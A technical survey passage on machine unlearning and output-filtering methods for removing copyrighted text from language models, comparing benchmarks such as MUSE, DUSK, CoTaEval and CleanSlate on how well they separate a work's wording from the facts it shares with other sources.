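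The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original model. The model's score on a test of familiarity with the novels fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general benchmarks fell slightly. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

Eldan and Russinovich warned that the model might also forget the Wikipedia article about the books, and suggested further training to restore that knowledge. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), a survey, lists answers from the unlearned model denying that J. K. Rowling wrote the series, or that a series called "Harry Potter" existed. Copyright gives Rowling no control over either fact, but these answers were partly a success if the goal was to make the model forget everything about the books.

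### Choosing which tokens to unlearn

A more selective method gives each token in the forget set a weight, $w_t$, between 0 and 1:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \text{retain loss}$$

If a developer could give "commuters" a weight of 1 and "Tokyo" a weight of 0, the loss would target expression rather than facts. The selective methods from 2025 and 2026 use other criteria to set their weights.

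Wan and colleagues use two small assistant models. In one version, they train the first on all the data and the second only on the retain set, then select tokens to which the two assign very different probabilities. In principle, this matches the retrained-model standard. Both assistants should assign "Tokyo" a high probability, so the method should not select it, but it would still select the eleven-second figure.

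The method's best results came from assistants that learn word sequences, predicting each word from the four before it. If Wikipedia reports the earthquake in different words, training on Wikipedia won't help such an assistant predict "Tokyo" after "magnitude earthquake left", so the method could treat a shared fact as exclusive. The method also unlearns the two tokens on either side of each selected one. In the caption, selecting "swaying" would also lower the probability of "Tokyo".

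On the news benchmark, this version cut the wording score from 56 to 2 and the score for facts in the target articles from 64 to 1. The score for other articles fell to 20, compared with 17 for gradient ascent with a retain set and no selection. Wan and colleagues count the loss of the target articles' facts as a success. For a copyright request, the method would have removed almost all the facts in those articles, even though the newspaper doesn't own them.

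Zhou and colleagues identify "unwanted words" by asking ChatGPT or using DistilBERT, a small model that predicts hidden words. They class a word as general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly and as unwanted if it doesn't. DistilBERT might predict "train" after "the last" but would probably miss "6.2" and "commuters". This rule selects words that are hard to predict, whether they are facts or original expression. In their example, the unwanted word is the city where someone was born.

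They also found that leaving a word out of the loss doesn't protect it. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model got worse at predicting the general words too. Their method therefore trains the model normally on the general words and directly lowers the logits of the unwanted ones. It targets logits rather than probabilities because a model can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of all the others, which does more damage.

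With a retain set, the method cut the news model's wording score from 56 to 29 and its score for facts in the target articles from 64 to 55. The model kept most of the facts but also about half of the measured wording. A model retrained without the articles scored 20 for wording and 32 for facts, so even a model that has never read them can score above zero. On the Harry Potter books, the same method cut the wording score from nearly 100 to 0.3, but it also cut the score for questions about the books from 46 to 3.

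Two methods from 2026 select tokens without outside help. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) give more weight to tokens where the model's predictions are spread over many possibilities, which they take as a sign that the token carries information. Yüce and colleagues train a small scoring function alongside the model to look for tokens that the model can unlearn without getting worse on the retain set.

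Yüce and colleagues describe the tokens to forget as names, dates, quantities and similar details, and the tokens to keep as grammar and common phrases. That division suits deleting a private person's details, but it is nearly the opposite of what copyright requires. Their scoring rule could still spare a fact that also appears in the retain set, since suppressing "Tokyo" should conflict with any document there that names the city, but it would not protect a fact found only in the material being removed.

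Their experiments also suggest that the choice of loss matters, not only the choice of tokens. They tested unlearning on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, and scored each method by how much it forgot minus how much it damaged. With correct labels for every token, plain gradient ascent scored 39.5 out of 100. The same labels scored 86.2 with a loss of $p^\beta \log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This loss is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 2% when $\beta = 0.25$, so minimizing it doesn't push the probability below that point. Even with a perfect list of the reporter's phrases, a developer would still need a loss that stops lowering a token's probability once it is low enough, or the facts around those phrases could be damaged.

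### Methods aimed at recitation

Some methods try to stop a model from reciting books without identifying which of the books' words are expression. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on task vectors and handles removal requests one after another. For each book, its method, stable sequential unlearning, trains the model on the real text and on mismatched pairs, which join the opening of one passage to the end of another. The method updates only the weights that this training affects most, then subtracts the resulting change.

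One experiment used unlearning to remove ten Project Gutenberg books, one after another, from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model that had first been trained briefly on them. After the tenth, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had fallen from 66% to 60%, compared with zero when ordinary task vectors were used. The experiment is better evidence about damage to the model than about protecting authors, because the model recited little of the books to begin with. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its continuations of the tenth book scored 0.146 before unlearning and 0.139 afterwards, while books not targeted for removal scored 0.138 from the start.

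SUV, the method by Xu and colleagues, first identifies the passages a model can recite. A program moves through each book, gives the model a short piece, compares its continuation with the real one, and lists the passage if the two are similar enough. The model then writes a substitute continuation in a different genre, and further training trains it to prefer the substitute to the original.

To limit side effects, SUV compares each unlearning step, $g_p$, with a step that would preserve performance on ordinary instructions, $g_u$. If they point in conflicting directions, it removes the conflicting part:

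$$\tilde{g}_p = g_p - \frac{\langle g_u, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_u \rVert^2}\, g_u$$

The dot product $\langle g_u, g_p \rangle$ is negative when the steps conflict. SUV also penalizes large changes to weights that matter more for ordinary instructions than for the listed passages.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 well-known books, most of them under copyright. In the version that unlearned the most, the number of passages whose continuations scored above 0.5 for similarity fell from 1,264 to 23, while the MMLU score fell by less than one percentage point. The highest-scoring passage still reached 0.86, so a few long recitations may survive even when the total drops sharply.

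Selecting only memorized passages leaves most of each book untouched, which should help preserve what the model has learned about it. Substituting a made-up continuation is harmless for a novel, but for news such as the earthquake report, it could train the model to favor a version in which no earthquake hit Tokyo. A developer could instead use a plain paraphrase that keeps the magnitude, the city and the eleven seconds but leaves out the commuters.

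*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) targets only exact wording. Russinovich had earlier helped remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, but Obliviate is meant to keep that knowledge and stop the model from reciting the novels. It chooses which tokens to change by their position. In the main experiments, it skips five tokens, changes the next one and repeats this through the passage. If each word in the caption were one token and the count started at the first word, Obliviate would change "Tokyo" and "last" but not "commuters".

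At each selected position, Obliviate takes the model's ten most likely tokens, deletes the most likely one and rescales the other nine to add up to 1. Suppose "Tokyo" had a probability of 70%, "Japan" 12% and "Osaka" 6%, with the other seven sharing the remaining 12%. The new target would be 40% for "Japan" and 20% for "Osaka". The complete loss is

$$L = \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_m L_{\text{maintain}}$$

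where $L_{\text{forget}}$ measures the distance from these new targets and $L_{\text{maintain}}$ penalizes changes at all the other positions. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance. Without the second term, the model broke down.

Russinovich and Salem tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights, training each one to reproduce ten synthetic articles of about 380 words. After they applied Obliviate, the longest match fell from more than 360 words to four or five. On excerpts from ten famous books in the models' original training data, it fell to between two and five words.

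The longest match was about five words, and the number of shared word pairs also dropped sharply, so the model doesn't seem to have just kept reciting the text with every sixth word swapped. Changing one token often changes the rest of the continuation. Even when Obliviate changed only about 2% of the tokens, the longest match in the synthetic articles fell to 68 words.

Russinovich and Salem say that general benchmark scores always fell by less than 1%, but their results show drops of about two percentage points for one model, Qwen, on a commonsense reasoning test. The other changes were small. These benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, so a model could keep its scores and still get a specific fact wrong, such as which city an earthquake struck.

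## Can a document be removed without the facts it shares with other documents?

A test can show whether unlearning has damaged shared facts, such as which city the earthquake struck, only if it includes questions about them. The best-known test of copyright unlearning includes such questions only by accident, and it counts correct answers as failures.

### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets six requirements for an unlearned model. Three reflect what the owner of the removed text might want. The model should not reproduce the text's wording, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three reflect the developer's interests. The model should stay useful and cope with large and successive removals.

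MUSE randomly divides BBC news articles into a set to forget, a set to retain and a set that is kept out of training. For books, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain fan wiki articles about them.

The ban on answering questions covers both facts and expression. One news question asks what post the politician Stuart McDonald has taken up. The answer, treasurer of the Scottish National Party, is a fact anyone may report. One Harry Potter question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is her line from the novel, "There's more in the frying pan." A correct answer to either question raises the same score, although the second answer repeats J. K. Rowling's dialogue.

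Lee and colleagues compare each method with models retrained without the texts, which scored 33.1 out of 100 on the news questions and 28.9 on the Harry Potter ones. NPO with a retain set cut the wording score for news from 58.4 to 1.2, one of the best results for copyright, but it fails by this standard because the score for facts in the same articles was still 54.6. It also damaged the model's knowledge of facts in other articles, as it did in later tests. Such damage tended to grow when the researchers removed more articles or made several removals in a row, as a newspaper's requests might require.

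Suppose the earthquake report is in the forget set and no retained article mentions the earthquake. If unlearning makes the model forget that the earthquake hit Tokyo, its score on the forget set improves and its score on the retain set stays the same. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that lost only the report from one that lost all knowledge of the earthquake.

MUSE's forget and retain sets share no articles, but they do share facts. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, used software to convert both sets into short statements, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School", and looked for exact matches. They found that 31.7% of the facts in the news forget set and 33.7% of those in the novels also appeared in the retain set. Among the facts covered by MUSE's own questions, 91 of 193 for news and 2,449 of 2,922 for the novels appeared in both sets.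 A model that answers those questions correctly may have learned the answers from the retain set.

These figures are rough. Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only 76% of the news statements and 61% of those about Harry Potter were accurate. The large overlap for the novels is unsurprising, since a fan wiki exists to describe them. Rowling invented those details, so their appearance on a wiki doesn't make them free to use.

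### 120 invented professors

Jeung and colleagues designed DUSK to measure shared facts separately. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors with 20 details each, such as a hobby, an office number and a favorite theorem. GPT-4 then wrote profiles of them in five styles: a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news story that puts the main facts first, and a bulleted list.

The profiles make up five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time, and each document also has 12 professors who appear nowhere else. For example, all five documents list Professor Tadao Miyashimizu's hobby as ikebana, the Japanese art of flower arranging. After one document is removed from a model, the model should still be able to name his hobby, because the other four documents include it.

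The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on all five documents and then tried to remove the first from it. For comparison, they made a retrained model by training another copy of Llama on only the other four. This copy didn't have to start from random weights, because the invented professors weren't in Llama's original training data.

DUSK tests whether the model can still reproduce the removed document's wording by giving it the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. The main measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L also scores the model's answers to three sets of questions, which cover the facts found only in the removed document, the shared facts, and the facts found only in one of the other documents. A fifth measure averages the model's scores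 on six general exams.

The last two measures rely on a membership test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. One applies the test to the removed document and the other to the retained documents. Both compare the result with that of the retrained model.

Unlearning methods make several passes, or epochs, over the data. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first epoch in which its score for facts found only in the other documents was below 70, down from 88.7 at the start.

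The evaluation covered nine configurations. Six used either gradient ascent or NPO, applied alone, with a retain set, or with a KL penalty. The other three were RMU, task vectors, and task arithmetic, which applies gradient ascent to the best-memorized passages before subtracting a task vector. All scores are out of 100.

| Model or method | Wording of removed document | Facts only in removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in other documents | General exams |
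|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.1 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain set | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
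| NPO with KL penalty | 29.7 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The retrained model lost nearly everything that only the removed document contained and kept nearly all the shared facts. None of the nine methods came close to this.

Wording was the easiest thing to remove. Seven of the nine methods produced models with lower wording scores than the retrained model, meaning their continuations resembled the document less than those of a model that had never read it. But the models from all nine methods still answered far more questions about the document's unique facts than the retrained model did.

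Removal damaged the model's knowledge of shared facts more than its knowledge of facts found only in other documents. After gradient ascent, the score for shared facts was 48% below the retrained model's, compared with 38% for the other facts. Every other method also damaged shared facts more, except RMU, whose two losses were about equal. Scores on general exams fell by 12% at most, and usually by much less, so a developer who checked only those would have missed most of the damage.

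After task arithmetic, the model kept about a third of its original score on both shared and unique facts, so the method hardly distinguished between them. The model kept 51% on shared facts and 29% on unique ones after gradient ascent, and 74% and 51% after NPO. The gap is nearly the same for these two methods, which suggests that NPO removed less of both kinds of fact but was no more selective.

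Even this gap may be partly due to how Jeung and colleagues built the documents. The removed document contains one profile of each shared professor but five of each unique professor, one in every style. Each epoch therefore trained the model to forget a unique professor five times as often as a shared one. Gradient ascent still halved the score for shared facts.

On the membership tests, no method came within 5% of the retrained model for both the removed and retained documents. This matters more for privacy than for copyright, since a publisher suing a developer might even prefer that signs of training remain.

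### How much DUSK says about copyright

Under the stopping rule, a method's results are recorded only after the model has lost a good part of what it knew from the other documents, even if it stopped reciting the removed one much earlier. A developer concerned only with wording could have stopped sooner and might have kept more facts. The researchers also checked the score only once per epoch, so NPO stopped at 69.6 and gradient ascent at 52.5. Some of NPO's advantage on shared facts may therefore come from stopping after less damage.

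DUSK's documents also contain little expression to remove. GPT-4 was instructed to use only the supplied details and not to paraphrase, which probably explains why the retrained model still scored 35.5 for wording. The wording score also treats a writer's choice of words and a plain statement of fact alike. In the magazine feature, Miyashimizu "finds solace in the art of Ikebana", which reflects at least some choice by a writer, while in the bulleted list he "enjoys the hobby of Ikebana", which is close to the only way to say it.

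Word overlap is a better measure for the answers, because GPT-4 was instructed to keep them to a word or a short noun phrase. But a model that gives Miyashimizu's hobby as "flower arranging" still scores zero, because that phrase shares no words with the expected answer.

The bigger problem is that DUSK counts it as a success when a model loses the facts found only in the removed document. If the professors were real, anyone could use those facts. NPO's score of 43.0 would then mean the model had lost about half of the facts it should have been allowed to keep, and the retrained model's 5.2 would be the worst result in the column.

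*The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which two of DUSK's creators later co-wrote, classifies copyright takedowns as suppression. Under that classification, DUSK's score for unique facts measures something a takedown doesn't need.

Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that invented data may not reflect the richness of real writing. Llama also learned about the professors in five quick passes, whereas a real fact may appear in thousands of documents throughout a model's training. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) point out that earlier research usually took the training process as given. Their paper, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, examines how that process affects later unlearning.

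Some evidence suggests that widely repeated facts are harder to remove. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models could unlearn claims made in scientific papers, using two differently worded forget sets. When unlearning one version of a claim also made a model forget the other, the claim tended to come from a paper with few citations. Claims from highly cited papers were more resistant, probably because many other papers repeat them.

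Citations are only a proxy for how often a claim appears in the training data. But the result suggests that the location of a major earthquake would survive unlearning better than DUSK's scores imply. A shared fact that appeared in only two local newspapers would be at greater risk of being lost.

### Newer methods and tests

In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) studied overlap in users' questions instead of in documents. They asked models that had unlearned Harry Potter two questions in one message, such as what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called. The second question is about Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*, so the model should still answer it.

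Hu and colleagues compared the answers with those of the original model. After gradient ascent, answers to questions about other books scored 0.31 when the questions were asked alone and 0.14 when they were asked with a Harry Potter question. For NPO, the scores were 0.30 and 0.15. The paper gives no comparable score for the original model, so some of the drop may come from answering two questions at once. Even so, users often mix topics, and someone might well ask both where the earthquake struck and what the newspaper's reporter compared the towers to.

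Newer methods do better on the older benchmarks. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that, on MUSE's Harry Potter texts, its method preserved much more of the knowledge meant to be kept than several earlier methods did. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), which selects individual tokens to unlearn, reports more forgetting and less damage on TOFU's fictional authors and on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) still calls MUSE and TOFU the "gold-standard" unlearning benchmarks. But none of these three benchmarks scores shared facts separately, so better results on them don't show that a method can remove a document while keeping the facts it shares with others.

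In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use real facts to test more closely the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. They ask about the target facts in many ways, in case a model has forgotten only one phrasing, and check whether it has lost other knowledge. Their method balanced forgetting and retention best on three language models. However, they define the facts to keep as those that do not overlap with the target. This suits a request to forget a particular fact, but not a request to forget one newspaper's account of a fact that other newspapers also reported.

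Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new test questions and found that unlearned models had lost harmless knowledge even where standard benchmarks showed little damage.

### Designing a model for removal

The best evidence that a model can lose one document and keep the shared facts comes from a model designed for that purpose. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They used software to separate facts that appear in several articles from those that appear in only one.

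They measured knowledge with a truth ratio, which compares the probability of the right answer with the average probability of plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{\text{average } P(\text{wrong answers})}$$

If a model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 60% and gives "Osaka", "Kyoto" and "Nagoya" 10% each, the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of each wrong answer is 6. The study counts any ratio above 1 as knowledge of the fact, which is a fairly low bar. Removing articles with gradient ascent or NPO lowered the ratio at similar rates for shared and article-specific facts. This result, from real articles, supports DUSK's main finding.

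Ghosal and colleagues divide the neurons (small computing units) in each layer of their model into two groups. Every article uses the 500 shared neurons. The other 8,000 form a pool they call sinks. Each article uses only 100 of these, and its title determines which ones.

Suppose only one article mentions that the towers swayed for eleven seconds. Training on that article pushes both the shared neurons and the article's sinks to learn the figure. The sinks learn it first, because every other article also changes the shared neurons and interferes with what they have learned, while far fewer articles change any given sink. Once the sinks predict the figure well, further training on the article does little to store it in the shared neurons. A fact that many articles mention, such as the earthquake's location, keeps being reinforced in the shared neurons.

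To remove an article, the developer stops using its sinks. In the experiments, the model used the most similar article's sinks instead. Shared facts were largely unaffected, and most article-specific facts disappeared. A retrained model could also work out most of the remaining ones from other articles. The design averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

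This is close to retraining without the article and has the same drawbacks for copyright. The model would lose the eleven seconds, while a widely quoted line about commuters would probably be stored in the shared neurons and remain.

A developer also has to adopt the design and decide what counts as a source before training, so it can't help with an existing model. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested it on models much larger than their own. They also leave open how to turn a model built this way into a chatbot without losing the separation between sources.

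Disabling the sinks leaves the article's contribution in the weights. A developer can erase it permanently by setting those sinks' weights to zero, but other articles use the same sinks. With 6 million articles, each sink serves about 75,000 of them. Since every article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks, chosen more or less at random, erasing 55 articles would disable about half of the pool:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{8000}\right)^{55} \approx 0.5$$

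A newspaper might ask a developer to remove thousands of articles. The developer could avoid erasing so many sinks by treating everything from one publisher as a single source, which Ghosal and colleagues suggest copyright might require. But removing that source would also remove every fact that only that newspaper had reported.

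## Can a model stop reciting a work and still know about it?

After verbatim suppression, a model should no longer recite the earthquake report but should still be able to say where the earthquake struck and how long the towers swayed.

### A test that counts lost facts as damage

CoTaEval was the first benchmark of copyright removal built on the principle that copyright does not protect facts. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) cite *Feist* and *Harper & Row* for this principle. They argue that a model should still be able to output the fact that Barack Obama was the 44th US president after a publisher has a news article mentioning it taken down.

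The news data consists of CNN articles with questions and answers, and the book data consists of chapters with summaries. In the recitation test, the model continues a text from its opening, and eight measures compare the continuation with the original. Two measure long exact matches, five measure near copies, and one uses embeddings to compare meaning. The test for facts consists of 500 questions about the blocked articles and 500 about other CNN articles. Each answer is scored by its word overlap with the correct one.

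For the main test of memorization, Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chatbot on the CNN articles and tried several ways to stop it from reciting 1,000 of them. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. They used one from Microsoft's Bing Chat that told the model not to violate copyright.

Two other methods act while the model is writing. MemFree checks each token before the model outputs it and picks another if the token would complete a short sequence from a blocked article. Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, searches for the blocked article that best matches the prompt. It then computes the model's scores for the next token with and without the article in view, and steers away from whatever the article makes more likely:

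$$\text{new score} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{without}} - \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{with}}$$

Wei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3. Suppose "Tokyo" scores 4 without the earthquake report and 8 with it, while "Osaka" scores 2 without the report and 1 with it. The new score for "Tokyo" is $4 \times 4 - 3 \times 8 = -8$, and for "Osaka" it is $4 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 = 5$. The model would name the wrong city, because the method penalizes the report's facts along with its wording.

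They also tried adding random noise to the model's scores and using four unlearning methods. One of these unlearning methods, preference optimization, trains the model to respond to blocked material with "I don't know."

| Method | Win rate against recitation | Facts in blocked articles | Facts in other articles | Academic exam | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
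| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

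The win rate is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random article and measure. It ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much recitation is left.

No method did well on every measure. The three with the highest win rates were all unlearning methods, and they cut the model's score for facts in the blocked articles by 30% to 58%. They did at least as much damage to its knowledge of facts in articles that nobody had asked to remove. Preference optimization looks like the best of the three, but it lowered the model's conversation quality score from 4.7 to 2.4.

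Part of this damage comes from how Wei and colleagues chose the settings. For each unlearning method, they looked for the setting that reduced similarity most while keeping at least about 40% of the original fact scores. Gradient difference kept 42% for the blocked articles, so the table shows it near the harshest setting they would accept. A gentler one might have kept more facts and more of the wording. They also dropped questions whose answers appeared in the retain set, so a method couldn't preserve the tested facts just by training on the retained articles.

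R-CAD's perfect record on facts is misleading because the method switches on only when its search finds a close match, which short questions rarely produced. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right article for every question, the score for facts in blocked articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7, consistent with the Tokyo example.

MemFree kept most of the facts, but the model easily got around it by adding a space or misspelling a word, which broke the exact match, and then continuing to recite the article. The system prompt kept about four fifths of the fact score and reduced recitation on average, but the model sometimes failed to follow it and recited long passages.

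The system prompt's success also depended on the model. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues put the blocked article in the prompt, as a chatbot with a search engine might. The system prompt's win rate was 59.1% with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 but 28.4% with the 70-billion-weight version.

### Reading the news and book results

None of the methods prevented outputs close in meaning to the original. For news this is hardly a failure, since any two accurate accounts of the same earthquake have similar meanings. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that when a work is mostly factual, only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. On that view, only the other seven measures matter for CNN's articles.

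The book results are less useful. CoTaEval tests books only with the chapter already in the prompt, so it doesn't measure what a model has memorized from them. It tests what the model can still do with a book by asking it to summarize the chapter. Judge Stein's ruling on *A Game of Thrones* suggests that a detailed summary of a novel can copy protected expression, so a high score on that task isn't clearly good.

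### Leaving the facts alone

Later methods that work on the output have done better at keeping facts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, adapted CoTaEval's tests for a newer Llama model. After the model finishes an answer, their system, BloomScrub, searches it for passages copied from a collection of protected articles and has a language model rewrite them. It repeats this until no long copied passage is left or it reaches a limit.

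On the CNN articles, BloomScrub cut the longest match with the original from 314 characters to 50, while the score for factual questions stayed at 27.7. With a system prompt instead, the longest match rose to 575 characters. BloomScrub does better on facts because details such as "Tokyo" and "eleven seconds" are too short to count as copied passages, so they don't trigger a rewrite.

Some of the long matches that remained were names, such as the 62-character name of a Mormon fundamentalist church. A reporter has no other way to name the church, so this is close to what courts call merger.

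He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine two models as they write. The "safe" model has learned only from public domain and openly licensed text, and the "risky" one from everything. For each possible next token $v$, the method mixes their probabilities:

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(v)^{w}\; p_{\text{risky}}(v)^{1-w}$$

The weight $w$ is just large enough to keep the result within a set distance of the safe model, measured by KL divergence. Each token adds to this allowance, and any unused part carries over to the next token. This gives an average-case version of the near access-freeness that Vyas and colleagues defined.

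Suppose the allowance is 0.5 per token, and the safe model gives "eleven" one chance in 1,000. Stating the figure with certainty uses $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, which the model has accumulated by its fourteenth token if the two models' predictions have matched until then. If the safe model gives each word of a memorized paragraph a 5% chance, reciting the paragraph uses $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ per token, six times the allowance. The model can therefore state an occasional fact that only the newspaper reported, but it soon has to stop reciting. The method also starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt looks like the opening of a memorized text.

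He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, which copied more from 16 copyrighted novels than the safe model did. They looked for settings that removed at least 75% of this excess copying. At that level, 53% of the claims in biographies written by the combined model were accurate, compared with 37% for MemFree or R-CAD and 9% for the safe model alone. System prompts did not reach that level with any of the six model pairs tested.

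These biographies were not about the novels, so the result shows that the model kept its general knowledge, but not that it kept its knowledge of what happened in the books it had stopped reciting.

### Somebody has to choose the forget set

CoTaEval gives each unlearning method the exact articles to forget. A real request is more likely to name a song or a book, and the developer then has to find the training text that led the model to recite it. Jha and colleagues call this step forget set curation, and in August 2026 they published a benchmark for it, CleanSlate.

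The difficulty is that lines from popular works appear in many other documents. The researchers found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in code, a news story, a sandwich review, an answer on the programming site Stack Overflow that used the song as filler text, and a page of pickup lines that used it as relationship advice. Of the works in their benchmark, 98.6% had at least one five-word match in one training collection. The median work matched 119 documents, and one matched 45,338.

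Song lyrics can spread across the web very quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on December 31, 2024, and the January 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, already contained 50-word strings that together covered the entire song. Some of these strings appeared more than 10,000 times.

New songs also contain text from older documents. Besides the 1910 poem quoted in The Weeknd's "Red Terror", recent songs shared wording with older forum posts, religious texts and reviews. Adding the poem to the forget set may make the model forget lines that the songwriter doesn't own, but if the poem is left out, the model may still be able to recite part of the song.

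Models were most likely to recite the parts of a work that appeared most often in the training data, such as choruses and famous quotations. This is only a correlation, and a chorus also repeats within the song itself. Two models gave high probabilities to the repetitive chorus of "Drive", another Weeknd song, which came out after they were trained.

Preventing a model from completing target passages can require deleting a large share of its training data. In the retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues, the new models still completed about 40% of the target passages when only exact copies had been deleted. Reducing this to about 1% required deleting every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the roughly 150,000 target passages, which removed 31% of the training data.

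### What CleanSlate found

CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books. Jha and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each, they picked 50 works that the model could partly recite (38 for one model, which had memorized fewer) and tried to suppress them.

They split each work into overlapping pieces, gave the model 100 characters and checked the probability of the next 100. They counted a passage as extractable at a probability of 0.001, the threshold used in the studies of memorized books, although 100 characters is about half the length of the usual 50-token test. They used the other songs and books to test whether the model could still recite works that nobody had asked to suppress, and 12,088 short questions about the songs and books to test whether it still knew their contents.

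Three of the forget sets came from searches. Two searched different training collections with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and the third looked for exact matches. The fourth set consisted of the passages the researchers would test the model on. A developer could not count on knowing these passages, but using them shows how well unlearning works when the search is perfect.

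The table gives averages. The first two results columns show the fall in the number of extractable passages, and the last shows the change in the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Forget set | Unlearning method | Models | Target works | Other works | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main training data | SimNPO | 6 | −21.4% | −23.4% | −1.1 points |
| BM25, later training data | SimNPO | 6 | −20.5% | −26.1% | −1.5 points |
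| Exact matches | SimNPO | 6 | −21.6% | −26.2% | −1.2 points |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 6 | −99.4% | −86.3% | −6.5 points |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 3 | −100.0% | −84.9% | −9.6 points |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 3 | −100.0% | −84.1% | −2.6 points |
| Test passages | RMU | 3 | −67.5% | −66.1% | −1.2 points |
| BM25, main training data | UNDIAL | 3 | −98.2% | −83.5% | −1.6 points |
| Exact matches | UNDIAL | 3 | −84.5% | −79.0% | −2.1 points |

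With SimNPO, the forget sets found by searching reduced recitation of other works slightly more than recitation of the target works. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, losing 17 to 29% of the target passages and 51 to 56% of the passages from other works. Only the two largest models, Olmo 3 32B and Gemma 3 12B, lost more of the target passages than of the others with all three searches, and for Gemma the difference was never more than three percentage points.

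UNDIAL got very different results from the same forget sets, so the searches had evidently found enough material to stop the models from reciting the targets. But the table doesn't prove that UNDIAL has the better formula, because Jha and colleagues trained with UNDIAL for two passes over the data and with SimNPO for one, and they gave SimNPO's forgetting loss an eighth of the weight.

The forget sets also differed in size. For Olmo 3 32B, there were 67,323 test passages, while the searches supplied between about 2,700 and 6,400. Because the number of passes was fixed, a larger set meant more training, which partly explains the near-total suppression in the fourth row. The searches covered training data assembled for the Olmo 3 models, which was only a proxy for the other four models' training data.

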